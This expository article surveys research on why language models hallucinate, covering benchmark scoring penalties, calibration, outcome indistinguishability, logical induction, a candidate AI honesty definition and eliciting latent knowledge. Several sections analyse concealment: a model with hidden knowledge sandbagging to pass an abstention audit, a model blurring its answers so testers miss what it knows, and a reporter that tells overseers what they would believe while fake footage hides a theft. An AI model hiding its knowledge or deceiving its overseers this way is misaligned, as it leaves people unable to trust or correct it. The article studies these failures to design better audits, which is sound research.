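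Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, mostly from two public leaderboards. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests whether a software patch works, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so admitting ignorance could still score lower than a *hallucination*, a plausible falsehood from a model.

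The survey covers each benchmark's main score. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares stated confidence with accuracy, but a model that got every answer wrong would have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time. The survey is only indirect evidence about training, since a benchmark is not necessarily a training reward. The argument is that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by these scores. This seems plausible, but the survey does not measure it.

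### Charging for errors

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose the trainer wants an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *q* of being right then expects to earn

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering. This is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so a coin-flip guess about squares earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, and abstaining wins.

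| Confidence target *t* | Cost of an error | Coin-flip guess | "I don't know" | Answer from the factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | 0 | 1 |

(The 2025 paper prints the cost at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this approach. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under harsh grading and one that guesses freely does better under lenient grading. Stating the penalty lets one model do well under both by adjusting how readily it answers.

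Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating the penalty for wrong answers would favor a simple safeguard, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They tested it on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the question included no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would have left it out. When the rule was stated, models with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty, though at a penalty of zero the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so a program that always printed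 "I don't know" would have beaten them.

Training a model to follow a stated target has been harder than one would expect from the formula. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that stated a random target in each training prompt and rewarded the model by the formula above. The trained models hallucinated at about the same rate whatever the target. Some researchers have argued that one model cannot serve every target because it lacks the capacity to optimize for all the penalties at once.

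Error penalties are closely related to proper scoring rules. Stating a confidence *c* is equivalent to answering at every target below *c* and abstaining at every target above it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) adds up the rewards over all targets, with a weight *w*(*t*) on each, and proves that no positive weighting lets a model gain by misstating its confidence. With *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*), the total is 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is one point for being right minus the Brier loss. A model that guesses about squares and states 50% confidence scores 0.25 on average, while one that guesses and states 90% scores 0.09.

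### From recognizing valid answers to generating them

Penalties for errors usually come in the later stages of training, but the errors start earlier, in *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make errors if it cannot recognize them, even if its training text contains none.

For each prompt *c*, they divide the plausible responses into a set *V*_c of valid ones, which can include "I don't know", and a set *E*_c of errors. The quantity to bound is err, the probability that the model generates an error. They compare it with performance on a classification task called *Is-It-Valid*. Half of the examples in this task are prompts with valid responses from the training distribution, and the other half are prompts with errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do the task. It accepts a response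 if the probability it gives that response is above 1/*K*, where *K* is the smallest number of errors available for any prompt, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of examples it gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|*V*_c| / min|*E*_c| − δ.

The middle term is small when each question has many possible wrong answers and few valid ones. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and the total the training distribution gives them.

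The proof treats errors the model accepts and valid responses it rejects separately. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with probability above 1/*K* given the prompt. The classification task pairs the prompt with that error at most half that often, so accepted errors contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

A calibrated model gives rejected responses about the same total probability as the training distribution does. In the training distribution, all of that probability belongs to valid responses. But the model gives each rejected response a probability of at most 1/*K*, and only a few of them are valid, so nearly all of the probability it gives to rejected responses must go to errors.

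The argument works only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted responses by the same factor and rescale the rest to compensate, the slope of the log loss has size δ. When δ is not zero, a simple adjustment would therefore lower the loss, and gradient descent will usually find it. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it produces calibrated probabilities as intended, but a calibrated model that cannot recognize valid answers generates false ones.

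Encrypted messages are one of their examples. The prompt asks "What is the decryption of *h*?", where *h* is the encrypted form of a random message from a set *M*, and the training data gives the correct message. A classifier *β-breaks* the encryption if it misjudges at most a fraction (1 − β)/2 of the pairs, so β is zero for blind guessing and one for a perfect classifier. If the model's classifier does not β-break the encryption, the model gives a wrong decryption with probability at least

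1 − β − 2/(|*M*| − 1) − δ.

If the messages are random 16-digit numbers, the third term is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so if the encryption is secure and the model is well calibrated, nearly every answer is wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but that reply never appears in the training data here, so the model's δ is 1 and the bound is consistent with its zero error rate.

That bound doesn't help with squares modulo *N*, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which makes the middle term at least 1 and cancels the rest of the bound. For multiple-choice questions with *C* options and no abstention, Kalai and colleagues prove that err is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the misclassification rate for some acceptance threshold. With two options, this lower bound equals the misclassification rate. An efficient classifier misjudges about half of the statements about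 squares, so a model forced to answer is wrong about half the time.

They also state this result in terms of the best classifier that a model's parameters could express. That version gives no useful bound for squares, because some setting of the parameters makes no mistakes, so the bound has to refer to the model that training actually produces.

The bound also does not separate errors that a better model could avoid from errors that no efficient model could avoid. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and counted one. Only the comparison with R1 showed that V3's errors were avoidable.

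The theorem grew out of work on facts with no pattern behind them, such as what a particular person had for lunch. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024; first posted in 2023) proved that a calibrated model hallucinates such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, which follow rules that a model can learn. Squares modulo *N* are systematic in this sense, and the obstacle to learning them is computational rather than statistical.

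Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, simplified the condition. They say that a model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If true statements are rare, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data, then a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, and more training data alone does not prevent this. A model could avoid hallucinating by only repeating what it had read. The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays much better than arithmetic. The digits of *N* determine which numbers are squares modulo *N*, so statements about those squares are not all equally likely to be true.

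None of these results makes hallucination inevitable for a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

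### What an abstaining system can never answer

A system that is allowed to abstain can avoid error by abstaining on every question. Two results show that even a system with unlimited time must sometimes abstain to avoid error.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain. It is *trusted* if people assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving each problem whose solution a human can prove.

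Their main example is checking whether a computer program finishes on every input. Let *A* be an accurate system for this task. They construct a program, which they call Gödel_program, that takes another program *P* and a record *T* of a run of *A*. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether *T* is a genuine record of *A* concluding that *P* always finishes.
2. If so, it runs *P* on the input (*P*, *T*) and outputs something different from the result.
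3. If not, it stops immediately.

If *A* is accurate, Gödel_program always finishes, because it only runs programs that *A* has correctly certified. But *A* can never certify Gödel_program itself. If it did, running Gödel_program on its own code and the record of that certification would have to produce an output that differs from itself. Since *A* can't truthfully deny that the program finishes either, it has to abstain. Yet anyone who trusts *A* can conclude from this argument that the program finishes.

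The humans in this argument succeed only because they trust *A*, an assumption that *A* itself cannot safely use. If *A* is not trustworthy, their proof fails. A new system could certify the program that *A* cannot, but it would fail to certify some other program. The theorem concerns worst cases, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. The limit remains when a system states probabilities instead of verdicts. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that any system that always finishes, and whose stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones, must abstain on some program that provably finishes with probability at least 0.99.

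*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that must give the same correct answer however a question is worded. In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1, as quickly as possible, from two treatments that deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, she should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If both are 1/2, any division of the two seconds between the treatments is equally good.

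A question can also specify a rate indirectly, through a program that computes it to any desired precision. Suppose such a program outputs 0.5000 and keeps adding zeros. A system that always answers must eventually commit to an answer, but the program could simulate the system and, once it answers, add a digit that makes the answer wrong. Giving the system more time would not help, because the program can keep adding zeros until the system answers.

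Bastounis and colleagues prove that a computer program that accepts every equivalent wording of a problem and always answers will be wrong on infinitely many questions, even with unlimited time and storage. But if each problem has only one permitted wording, some program answers all of them correctly. Adding a separate checker does not solve the problem, because no checker, even a randomized one, can judge the program's answers correctly with better than even odds on every input.

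The proposed solution is a system with a time limit. If it finds an answer with a proof before the limit, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". It can answer any question that has a single best solution, given a long enough limit. If a question has several equally good solutions, it returns "I don't know" however long the limit is. The system can't determine in advance which kind of question it has, so "I don't know" could mean that it needs more time or that it will never find an answer.

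Anyone with the system's code can write a question that the system is guaranteed to get wrong. This question is about as long as the code, plus at most around 3,300 characters if the code is in MATLAB. For a large language model, that would be far more text than it can read at once. Bastounis and colleagues note that some shorter questions also cause errors. They argue that a system with human-level intelligence could not refuse long inputs, since a person with a scrollbar can answer simple questions about a text of any length.

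Both papers mainly concern what any program can compute, however long it runs. (Panigrahy and Sharan also prove time-limited versions, in which a system must abstain on a self-referential problem unless it runs for nearly as long as the program it is evaluating.) The proofs need no cryptographic assumption, and they don't apply to squares modulo *N*, where trial division eventually gives the right answer. A system that tries to factor *N* for a fixed time and abstains if it fails would never be wrong about squares. With a budget of 30 GPU-years, it could answer for RSA-896 but would abstain for RSA-2048.

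### Rewarding the wrong "I don't know"

With correct labels and a confidence target of 0.75, the scoring gives a model the right incentives whether or not it has the factors. A model that cannot tell squares from non-squares does best by abstaining, which scores 0 points, while a model with the factors does best by answering, which scores 1 point. But a trainer without labels cannot award that point.

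Such a trainer might mark certain questions as unanswerable and count "I don't know" as the correct reply. Some benchmarks already do this for questions that lack the necessary information. Kalai and colleagues cite one example that describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. Any model should reply "I don't know" to that question. But for a hard computation, the right reply depends on what the model can compute, which the trainer may misjudge.

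Suppose a trainer labeled every question about whether a number with Jacobi symbol +1 is a square modulo RSA-896 as unanswerable, and kept using those labels after Weis published the factors. A model would get full marks for saying "I don't know" whether or not it had learned the factors, and a model that had learned them would lose marks for answering truthfully.

Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing abstention by varying the confidence target and comparing how often a model answers and how often it is wrong. This can expose a model that guesses too readily. But a model with the factors could pass by behaving like a model without them. It would guess at random when the target is zero and errors carry no penalty, getting half of its guesses right, and it would abstain at targets of 0.75 and 0.9. It would score half a point less per question at a target of zero, and a full point less at the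 higher targets, than if it used the factors. But the audit would record the same rates of answers, errors and abstentions for both models.

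## Guarantees that hold only against efficient tests

If a model has no efficient way to find true answers about squares modulo *N*, a trainer cannot reasonably demand them, but can still demand probabilities that pass every efficient test. A model can meet that standard without knowing the truth, though not by guessing carelessly.

### Calibration within groups

Calibration is the simplest such test, but it is weak on its own. Suppose we pick random numbers below *N* that share no factor with it and ask whether each is a square modulo *N*. A quarter of them are squares, as with 77, so a model that answers 25% every time is perfectly calibrated.

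But this model doesn't use the Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute. Its 25% estimate is too high when the symbol is −1 and too low when it is +1.

*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group in some collection. For each group *S* and each probability *v* that the model states,

Pr[a statement is true, given that it belongs to *S* and the model gave it *v*] ≈ *v*,

apart from combinations too rare to matter. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea as a protection against discrimination, since predictions about loans or cancer can be right on average and still wrong for a particular group of people. The paper proves that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any true probabilities and any collection of large groups. The predictor needs to be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups, however complicated the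 truth is.

A model passes the tests for both Jacobi groups by giving a 0% chance that a number is a square when its symbol is −1 and a 50% chance when it is +1. If the collection also included the set of squares, a model would pass only if it gave the correct answer for every number. But a collection limited to efficiently recognizable groups excludes that set.

### Predictions that look like real outcomes

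Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, express the same demand in terms of distinguishers. Any predictor can generate simulated outcomes. If it gives a statement 70%, we toss a coin that lands on "true" 70% of the time. A distinguisher *A* then receives a question *i* with either its real outcome *o* or a simulated outcome *õ*, and it accepts (outputs 1) or rejects. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if, for every distinguisher in a chosen set,

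| Pr[*A*(*i*, *o*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*i*, *õ*) = 1] | ≤ ε.

The table applies this to a model that reports 50% for every number with Jacobi symbol +1 modulo *N*, where *N* is a product of two large primes.

| The test accepts when | Real outcomes | Simulated outcomes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the outcome is "square" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| the number is even and the outcome is "square" | 25% | 25% | negligible |
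| the outcome matches an efficient guess made without the factors | 50% | 50% | negligible |
| the outcome matches a calculation from the factors | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

A cleverer test would not help. Suppose some efficient test had an advantage of 0.01, accepting real outcomes more often than simulated ones. To judge a number, we could run the test on it twice, once with the outcome "square" and once with "non-square", and choose whichever outcome the test accepts. If it accepts both or neither, we toss a coin. This procedure would be right 51% of the time, which the quadratic residuosity assumption rules out. (If the test accepts simulated outcomes more often, we choose the outcome it rejects.)

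A model that always answers 50% therefore passes every efficient test, even though the true probability is always 0 or 1 and the model is off by 50 percentage points on every question. Dwork and colleagues describe such a prediction as the best understanding that is computationally feasible. They also warn that their methods can produce an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection can detect.

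### Finding a failing test and correcting for it

The same paper gives an algorithm for building a predictor that passes:

1. Predict 50% for every question.
2. Look for a test with an advantage greater than ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Correct every prediction using the failing test, and return to step 2.

The correction in step 3 is

*p*(*i*) ← *p*(*i*) + (Δ/2) × [*A*(*i*, 1) − *A*(*i*, 0)],

where Δ is the test's acceptance rate on real outcomes minus its rate on simulated ones. The algorithm rounds any result below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.

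In one example, the random numbers include both Jacobi symbols, and a test accepts when the symbol is −1 and the outcome is "square". The test never accepts a real outcome. With all predictions at 50%, it accepts a quarter of the simulated ones, so Δ is −0.25. The correction lowers the prediction for symbol −1 to 37.5%. If the search keeps finding this test, each further correction lowers that prediction by a quarter of its value, to 28%, then 21%. With ε = 0.01, the predictions pass the test after 12 corrections, when the prediction for symbol −1 is below 2%. The prediction for symbol +1 stays at 50% throughout.

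The algorithm always stops, because each correction reduces the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or about 3,300 for ε = 0.01. For tests like this one, each correction adds only two copies of the failing test to the predictor, so the predictor stays efficient if the tests are efficient.

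The algorithm needs real outcomes, which a trainer can supply by squaring and negating. Without them, the argument shows only that a suitable predictor exists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use a similar procedure in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* for questions that may be too hard for anyone to label, and they point out that nobody could run it.

A predictor that passes the tests may also fail later, when testers learn more. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding the new information to the questions and resuming the corrections, starting from the old predictor. A predictor that always answered 50% when asked whether a number is a square modulo RSA-896 would have needed this update as soon as Weis published the factors.

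### What the tester may see

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board might see only patients' files and outcomes, or it might also see the program's prediction for each of those patients. With query access, it can request predictions for other patients it chooses. With code access, it can read the program itself.

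These levels matter when a model has more information than its output shows. The next table compares four models on numbers with Jacobi symbol +1.

| Access | No factors, 90% or 10% at random | Factors, answers blurred to 60% or 40% | Factors, always 50% | No factors, always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Outcomes and predictions | fails | passes | passes | passes |
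| Queries | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Code | fails | fails | can fail | passes |

The random guesser fails as soon as the tester sees its predictions, because only half of its 90% claims are true.

The blurred model is harder to catch. It computes the right answer, reverses it for a pseudorandom 40% of the numbers, and assigns 60% confidence to the result. Its 60% claims are true 60% of the time, so it looks like an honest model that does slightly better than guessing. But a tester with query access can use Goldwasser and Micali's method to query the model on a number *x* multiplied by 1,000 different random squares. The model's reported probability that the number is a square will average about 52% if *x* is a square and 48% if it is not, which reveals the true answer for *x*. The tester can then distinguish real outcomes, which always match that answer, from outcomes simulated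 from the model's report on *x*, which match it only about 52% of the time.

A model that always says 50% gives the same replies whether or not its program contains the factors. To tell the difference, a tester would have to read the program, find the factors in it, and check the outcomes against them.

Query access also makes the standard much harder to meet for some other questions. A tester can use the predictor's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones, and so find errors it could not have found alone. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no efficient predictor can pass all the efficient tests that use query access. The proof assumes that counting cliques, which are groups of points in a network that all connect to each other, is as hard as computer scientists believe. A model with limited computing power therefore cannot always satisfy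 such testers, even by carefully expressing uncertainty. Dwork and colleagues take the result as an argument for giving auditors at least query access to risk-scoring programs, such as those used by courts.

### A market in mathematical statements

A mathematician judging how likely a conjecture is to be true has no real outcomes to learn from and can only think for longer. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask what probabilities would be reasonable in that position.

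Ordinary probability theory gives no guidance about how confident to be in facts that are hard to compute, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum, without doing any calculation.

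Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices instead. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets prices and traders buy and sell at them, while a slow process determines what shares are worth by proving theorems. A trader is efficient if it chooses its trades for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the statement was proved, gain 50 cents on each.

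A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce one. The main difficulty is that prices and trades depend on each other. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, buyers profit at any price below 50 cents and sellers profit at any other price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

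Distant digits of π illustrate such prices for facts that are hard to compute. Let the *n*th statement be "the Ack(*n*, *n*)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the usual form of the Ackermann function. Ack(*n*, *n*) is 3, 7 and 61 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and Ack(4, 4) has too many digits to write down. Every statement is short and either true or false, but on day *n* even the inductor has not had time to compute the digit.

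A sequence of statements is pseudorandom with frequency *p*, in the sense of the theorem, if no efficient method of selecting statements changes the long-run share that are true, even if the method uses the market's prices. More precisely, let *t*ᵢ be 1 if the *i*th statement is true and 0 otherwise, and let the selection method give each statement a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to infinity. Then

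(*w*₁*t*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) → *p*

for every such method. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for the *n*th statement on day *n* then also tends to *p*.

If the digits are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the price therefore tends to 10 cents. Roughly speaking, if it kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time and pay out 10 cents on average. If it kept falling to 5 cents, the trader could buy. (The actual proof also has to limit the trader's losses in unlucky runs.)

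Once the slow process has computed a digit, the price of the statement about it goes to $1 or $0, because any other price would let traders profit from a known fact. Before the computation, 10% was a reasonable probability, and statements about digits that haven't been computed yet stay near 10 cents.

Reasonable probabilities can look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine statements in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a single distant digit of π determines whether all the statements in a batch are true or all are false. The reasonable probability for each statement is 50%, and an extended version of the theorem gives that probability. But each batch is about nine times as large as all earlier ones combined, so at the end of a batch, either at least 90% or at most 10% of the statements so far have been true. A tester who treated the statements as independent would wrongly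 reject the 50% probabilities.

The theorems describe what happens as *n* grows but give no useful bound on how long it takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Outcome indistinguishability is easier to apply to a real model because it sets a fixed tolerance on a fixed distribution of questions.

### Estimates from explicit arguments

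*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a *heuristic estimator*, which takes a mathematical expression *Y* and a list of arguments Π and returns a best guess, G(*Y* | Π). The relevant reasoning is therefore an explicit input, whereas the price of a share does not show which calculations went into it. The estimator follows a *presumption of independence*, treating the parts of *Y* as unrelated until an argument shows a connection.

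*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is estimated at 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

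They also propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of this principle, which they model on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, is

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′), where Π′ is part of Π.

Before it receives the proof about √101, the estimator should predict that its next estimate will be 90 on average. If it could predict a rise, its estimate should already be higher.

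An estimator could satisfy this law trivially by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. The 2024 paper therefore also considers requiring the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with chosen quantities across a distribution of expressions. For one estimation problem, it proves that even computing a linear estimator with this property is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The 2022 paper left open whether any estimator can accept sound heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

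An ideal estimator would return 1/2 for a number with Jacobi symbol +1 if its list of arguments were empty, and 0 or 1 if the list included the factors. A language model comes with no list of what it has worked out, so a model that reports 50% may or may not have worked out the factors.

### A candidate definition of honesty

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is looking for a definition of honesty that could separate these states. Its list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes "Provably Correct vs Provably Honest", which arose from prover-estimator debate, a training method in which two models compete. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the method rewards correct answers under certain conditions. But when no perfect answer can be found, the theorems guarantee nothing, and AISI wants a guarantee that the debate at least produces the model's best guess.

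AISI's "initial guess" at a definition is that a model is honest if no small 𝒜-circuit is more than slightly better than chance at telling the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones. The idea seems to be that a model with an easy way to spot its errors could have used it to avoid them, so a model without one was giving its best guess.

A circuit is a network of simple operations called gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use 𝒜 for the set of strategies available to a debater, and they let a circuit query a function from 𝒜 at any gate. A query returns only the function's output, so even a very small circuit can use the result of a large computation if some function in 𝒜 performs it.

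Consider a model that has the factors of *N* and reports 50% for every number with Jacobi symbol +1. The definition divides runs into correct and incorrect ones, so suppose the model must also give an answer and always outputs "square". Its correct runs are then exactly those on squares.

If 𝒜 contains only the model's visible behavior, every query returns "square, 50%". These responses give the circuits no useful information, so under the quadratic residuosity assumption the circuits cannot do better than chance. The model therefore counts as honest even though its answers leave out what it can compute.

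Suppose instead that 𝒜 contains every function that a network of the model's size could compute. One of these functions has the factors of *N* built in, and a single query to it identifies the correct runs. The concealing model fails, but so does a model that never learned the factors, because 𝒜 contains that function either way. Using a new *N* for each question would avoid this, since no function of limited size can store the factors of every *N*. But then a model would have to get the factors from its prompt or calculate them during the run, and a circuit that sees only the question would have neither the factors from the prompt nor the calculated ones.

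𝒜 could separate the two models only if it contained what this particular model can easily compute from its parameters and intermediate results, including results it never reports. This corresponds to code access plus a record of the model's calculations.

With that access, a tester might expose the concealing model quickly. Suppose *N* is the product of two 1,000-bit primes, and a model with a billion 16-bit parameters stores one of them as consecutive bits. The tester could divide *N* by the 1,000-bit string that starts at each of the 16 billion positions. At a million divisions per second, this would take under five hours, and a division with no remainder would prove that the model has the factors.

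There is no particular reason to expect training to store a prime so neatly, though, and an unsuccessful search would not show that the model lacks the factors. One successful circuit shows that a model fails AISI's definition, but showing that it passes requires a proof that no small circuit succeeds, which more testing can't provide.

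## Eliciting latent knowledge: why correct feedback may not be enough

A tester who searches a model's parameters for a stored prime knows what to look for and can confirm a match by division. For most questions, nobody knows where a model stores the relevant information or in what form. The alternative is to train the model to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to do this when the trainers cannot observe the facts themselves. Researchers call this problem ELK, after the paper's title.

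### A vault, a diamond and a camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and motors. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

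Some sequences lead to the diamond being stolen while the footage still looks good, for instance because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the trick in some form, but people see only the footage. More cameras would help until a system could find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works at that point.

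They therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that receives the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Trainers can label only the easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the building and people can follow everything that happens, including clumsy tampering. They hope that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer honestly in hard ones.

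### Two reporters with the same score

To examine that hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans each reason with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities for each dependence. Given observations of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the others. Real neural networks are messier, but the researchers see no reason why that would make honest reporting easier.

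The predictor's variables may not match a person's. It might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is. The *direct translator* searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports its location. The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

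| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Appears in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in its place | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | no | no | yes |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | no | no | yes |
| Flawless fake footage hides the theft | no | yes | no |

The two reporters give the same answers to every training question, so they have the same loss under any scoring rule. If trainers mislabel a case, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces their mistake.

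### Harder cases and better labels

One response is to collect labels for cases that would fool an observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive colleagues who watch the footage, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, while an observer checks weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would miss the deception, so the operator's labels would penalize it.

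*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains an honest persona on data from an outside model that sees two system prompts, one biased and one unbiased, and is told which prompt produced each response. A reviewer who saw only the response could not have produced the same data, so simulating that reviewer is no longer enough to fit it.

A reporter could still simulate a more thorough person, one who checks all one hundred weaknesses. That simulated person would agree with the operator every time but would miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could help humans understand more, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that AI systems can always explain as much as they can predict. A program that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computing power to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.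 If computing power is limited, the predictor may represent facts that even humans with the best AI assistance miss.

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, ARC suspects that better data alone cannot solve the problem. Training would probably also have to reward or penalize something about the model's internal structure.

### Penalizing complex or slow reporters

When two reporters have the same loss, even a small penalty on some other property decides between them. Training then minimizes

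loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's weight.

A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator only if the translator is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but those definitions can be very long. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die depending on how many neighbors are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move diagonally.

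A reporter that simulates a person needs a table of how these objects behave, while one that translates directly needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. A pattern of a million cells takes a million entries to store and a million comparisons to recognize, but the table of behavior grows much more slowly as objects get larger. The direct translator is therefore more complex and slower than the simulator when the objects are large enough.

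The human simulator may be even simpler if the predictor already contains a model of people. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares two ways of using such a model. An honest reporter has to match the words of a question to the predictor's internal statements, while a human simulator can treat the question as a string of characters and look up the reply the predictor predicts a person would give. The honest reporter might use the predictor's knowledge of language, but that would be difficult if the predictor models people neuron by neuron. If that knowledge includes human mistakes, the simplest way to use it copies the mistakes too.

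A penalty on computing time relies on a different advantage of the direct translator. The translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reason from the footage for each question. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables and a typical answer depends on a large share of them, reading them could take longer than a person's entire chain of reasoning, and the advantage would disappear.

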